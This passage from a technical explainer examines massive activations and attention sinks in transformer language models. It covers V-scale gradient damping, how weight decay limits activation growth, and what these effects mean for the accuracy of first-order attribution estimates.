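The residual stream affects how far massive activations persist through the layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which studies small networks, reports that without residual connections, massive activations still form in early layers but mostly do not persist into later ones.

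Some open models already include similar components. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, add a learned number to the softmax denominator in each head, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released a month later, uses gated attention. Neither design is guaranteed to prevent massive activations. The gpt-oss design resembles the bias with k′ and v′ fixed at zero, which failed to eliminate them in GPT-2, except that the extra score is learned. Qwen3-Next is a linear-attention hybrid, and Su and colleagues found massive activations in several models of that type.

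### Damping the gradient at the sink

Chen and colleagues instead propose that massive activations form because they protect the residual stream from the gradient that collects at an attention sink, since RMSNorm passes back less gradient when the hidden state has a large norm. If so, reducing the gradient in some other way should make massive activations smaller and leave the sink in place.

They tested this with a change they call V-scale, which multiplies each value vector v by a factor that depends on its length:

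v̂ = φ(‖v‖²) · v, where φ(r) = r / (r + C)

C is a positive number that each head learns. The factor is close to 1 for long value vectors and close to 0 for short ones. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. It does not directly alter the attention weights, which depend only on queries and keys.

In the backward pass, the gradient that reaches v shrinks by two different factors:

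across v: r / (r + C)

along v: (r² + 3Cr) / (r + C)²

When the value vector v is short (r = C/9), the gradient across v is 10% of its original size and the gradient along v is 28%. When v is long (r = 9C), they are 90% and 108%.

V-scale also shortens the values in the forward pass, which could affect the result. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control model in which only the backward pass changes:

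v̂ = sg(v) + φ(‖v‖²) · v − sg(φ(‖v‖²) · v)

The function sg returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, so v̂ equals v. The backward pass uses only the gradient of the middle term.

In the model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale lowered the median ratio of the first token's gradient to that of other early tokens from 40.3 to 5.6. In the middle of the network, the first token's hidden state and the feed-forward outputs that create massive activations had much smaller norms. The attention sinks remained and grew slightly stronger in several layers. The same happened in a model with 1 billion parameters, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text hardly changed (22.83 with V-scale, 22.84 without). The backward-only control, trained only at 0.3 billion parameters, produced a similar reduction.

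The control is the most informative part of the experiment because, with the same weights, it computes exactly the same output as a standard model. Any difference in the final activations must therefore come from how the gradients shaped training. Damping may produce this result by removing the need for protection, as Chen and colleagues argue. It may also do so by weakening the training signal that leads earlier layers to build a massive activation, since part of that signal passes through the sink's value vectors.

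Their account also needs a reason for training to lengthen the hidden state, since the loss does not reward small gradients. Geometry offers one. The gradient g that comes back through RMSNorm is perpendicular to the hidden state h, so a step of size η against it gives

‖h − ηg‖² = ‖h‖² + η²‖g‖²

Each step makes h longer, and a larger gradient lengthens it more. The extra length then reduces later gradients. This is only a rough picture, because training adjusts weights, not hidden states.

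If Chen and colleagues are right, massive activations exist partly because their gradients are small. A low gradient would then reflect how the activation formed during training, and would be weak evidence about whether the model needs it.

### Growth under weight decay

The protective effect may explain why massive activations are large, but not why they stop growing. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied what limits their size. They trained small models, mostly with 51 million parameters, and examined saved checkpoints of the Pythia models. They count the largest entry at the sink token as a massive activation even when it is below 100, because small models rarely reach that threshold.

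Their explanation concerns the weights w that write to the massive dimension. AdamW, the optimizer they used, updates these weights by

w ← w − η(g̃ + λw)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. AdamW computes g̃ by dividing each entry of the averaged gradient by its typical recent size. The length of w stops growing when the two forces balance:

−⟨w, g̃⟩ / ‖w‖² = λ

where ⟨w, g̃⟩ is the dot product. If the force that lengthens w weakens in proportion to 1/m as the activation's size m increases, the peak size should be proportional to 1/√λ. Four times as much weight decay would then halve the peak.

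In training runs with different values of λ, the peak followed this rule closely, with a measured exponent between −0.51 and −0.57. Without weight decay, the activation never peaked during the run. McClendon and colleagues also continued training from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation size kept rising when they removed weight decay, and fell by 11% when they kept it and held the learning rate constant. The largest activation levelled off in the second case instead of falling, so the experiment establishes the cause of the decline better for activations in general than for the massive one.

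The balance explains the rise and the peak but not the later decline. In one run, the length of the weights behind the massive activation increased from 10.8 to 11.5 even as the activation shrank. McClendon and colleagues don't know why.

Sun and colleagues' 7B models fit this pattern. Without weight decay, the largest activation reached 12,275 instead of 3,818. With 200 billion training tokens instead of 100 billion, it fell to 1,848, although the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3%.

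McClendon and colleagues made one measurement that is close to an attribution score. With the raw gradient g in place of g̃, the product −⟨w, g⟩ is the first-order estimate of how much the loss would rise if w were set to zero. Divided by ‖w‖², it was about 0.0001 for the large dimensions in Pythia, a hundredth of the weight decay of 0.01. The force exceeded weight decay only after AdamW had rescaled the gradient. Training can therefore maintain a massive dimension against weight decay even when its raw gradient is very small. McClendon and colleagues did not set these weights to zero and measure the loss, so the estimate can't be checked against the true effect.

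They ablated the activations in Pythia-410m partway through training and measured attention. Removing one of the three largest dimensions reduced the attention on the sink by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. The earlier RMSNorm calculation also implies that removing large entries together has a larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone.

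### Whether the accounts conflict

The bias account concerns what a trained model uses massive activations for, and the other two concern how they become so large. The accounts are mostly compatible because they explain different properties of a hidden state, its direction and its length. Later blocks receive only the direction, since normalization removes the length. If the ordinary entries have a length of 30, a massive value of 300 accounts for 99.5% of the total length, and raising it to 3,000 changes the normalized vector only slightly. A constant key for the sink explains why one or two entries dominate, but not why they reach the thousands, which gradients and weight decay can explain.

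McClendon and colleagues also think their account is compatible with massive activations having a functional role, though they did not test whether the activations act as biases. V-scale contradicts only the stronger claim that attention sinks can't exist without very large values, which the normalization experiments also contradict.

Sun and colleagues trained a model only on its predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, with results that are harder for the gradient account to explain. The model's sink ratio fell to 13.0%, yet its largest activation rose to 38,470, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. Under the gradient account, fewer sinks should collect less gradient and so produce smaller activations. However, the sink ratio may be misleading here. Researchers often calculate it over the first 64 tokens, and this model received no training signal for its predictions at those positions. A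 ratio calculated this way would miss any sinks that form later in the text. Measuring the gradient at this model's first token would settle the question.

### A prediction for attribution

If massive activations cause the errors in first-order estimates, those errors should be smaller in models trained to avoid such activations. No one appears to have tested this, but the earlier RMSNorm example can be adapted to show the possible improvement. The peak activation in the model with one gate per head is 186. If that is the only massive value and the remainder again has length 30, removing it moves the normalized vector by 83, while the linear estimate is 10. The estimate is about eight times too small, compared with about 140 times for joint removal in the earlier example.

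Other sources of error would remain. Models with V-scale or sandwich norm keep their attention sinks, so a head that gives 99% of its attention to the sink would still have a saturated softmax. Gating removes most sinks but may bring back the same problem. If the gate is a sigmoid with output s, its slope is s(1 − s), as for the softmax, so the gradient is also very small when the gate is almost closed.

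DynamicTanh could create new false negatives. Owen and colleagues started α at 1.0 in the attention blocks. At that value, the tanh function maps an entry of 47 to almost exactly 1, and its slope there is almost zero. Setting the entry to zero would change the output from 1 to 0, but the first-order estimate of that change would be close to zero. Training can change α, so the size of this error depends on the learned value.

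The two 1B models of Chen and colleagues would suit a first test, because they share the same data and training schedule and have nearly equal perplexity. A researcher could remove the first token's largest entries in both models and compare the estimated change in loss with the true change. They should express the error as a fraction of the true change, since removing smaller activations may change the loss less. If the fraction is much lower with V-scale, the size of the activations is a major cause of the error. If it stays the same, the saturated softmax is a more likely cause, because both models have strong attention sinks.
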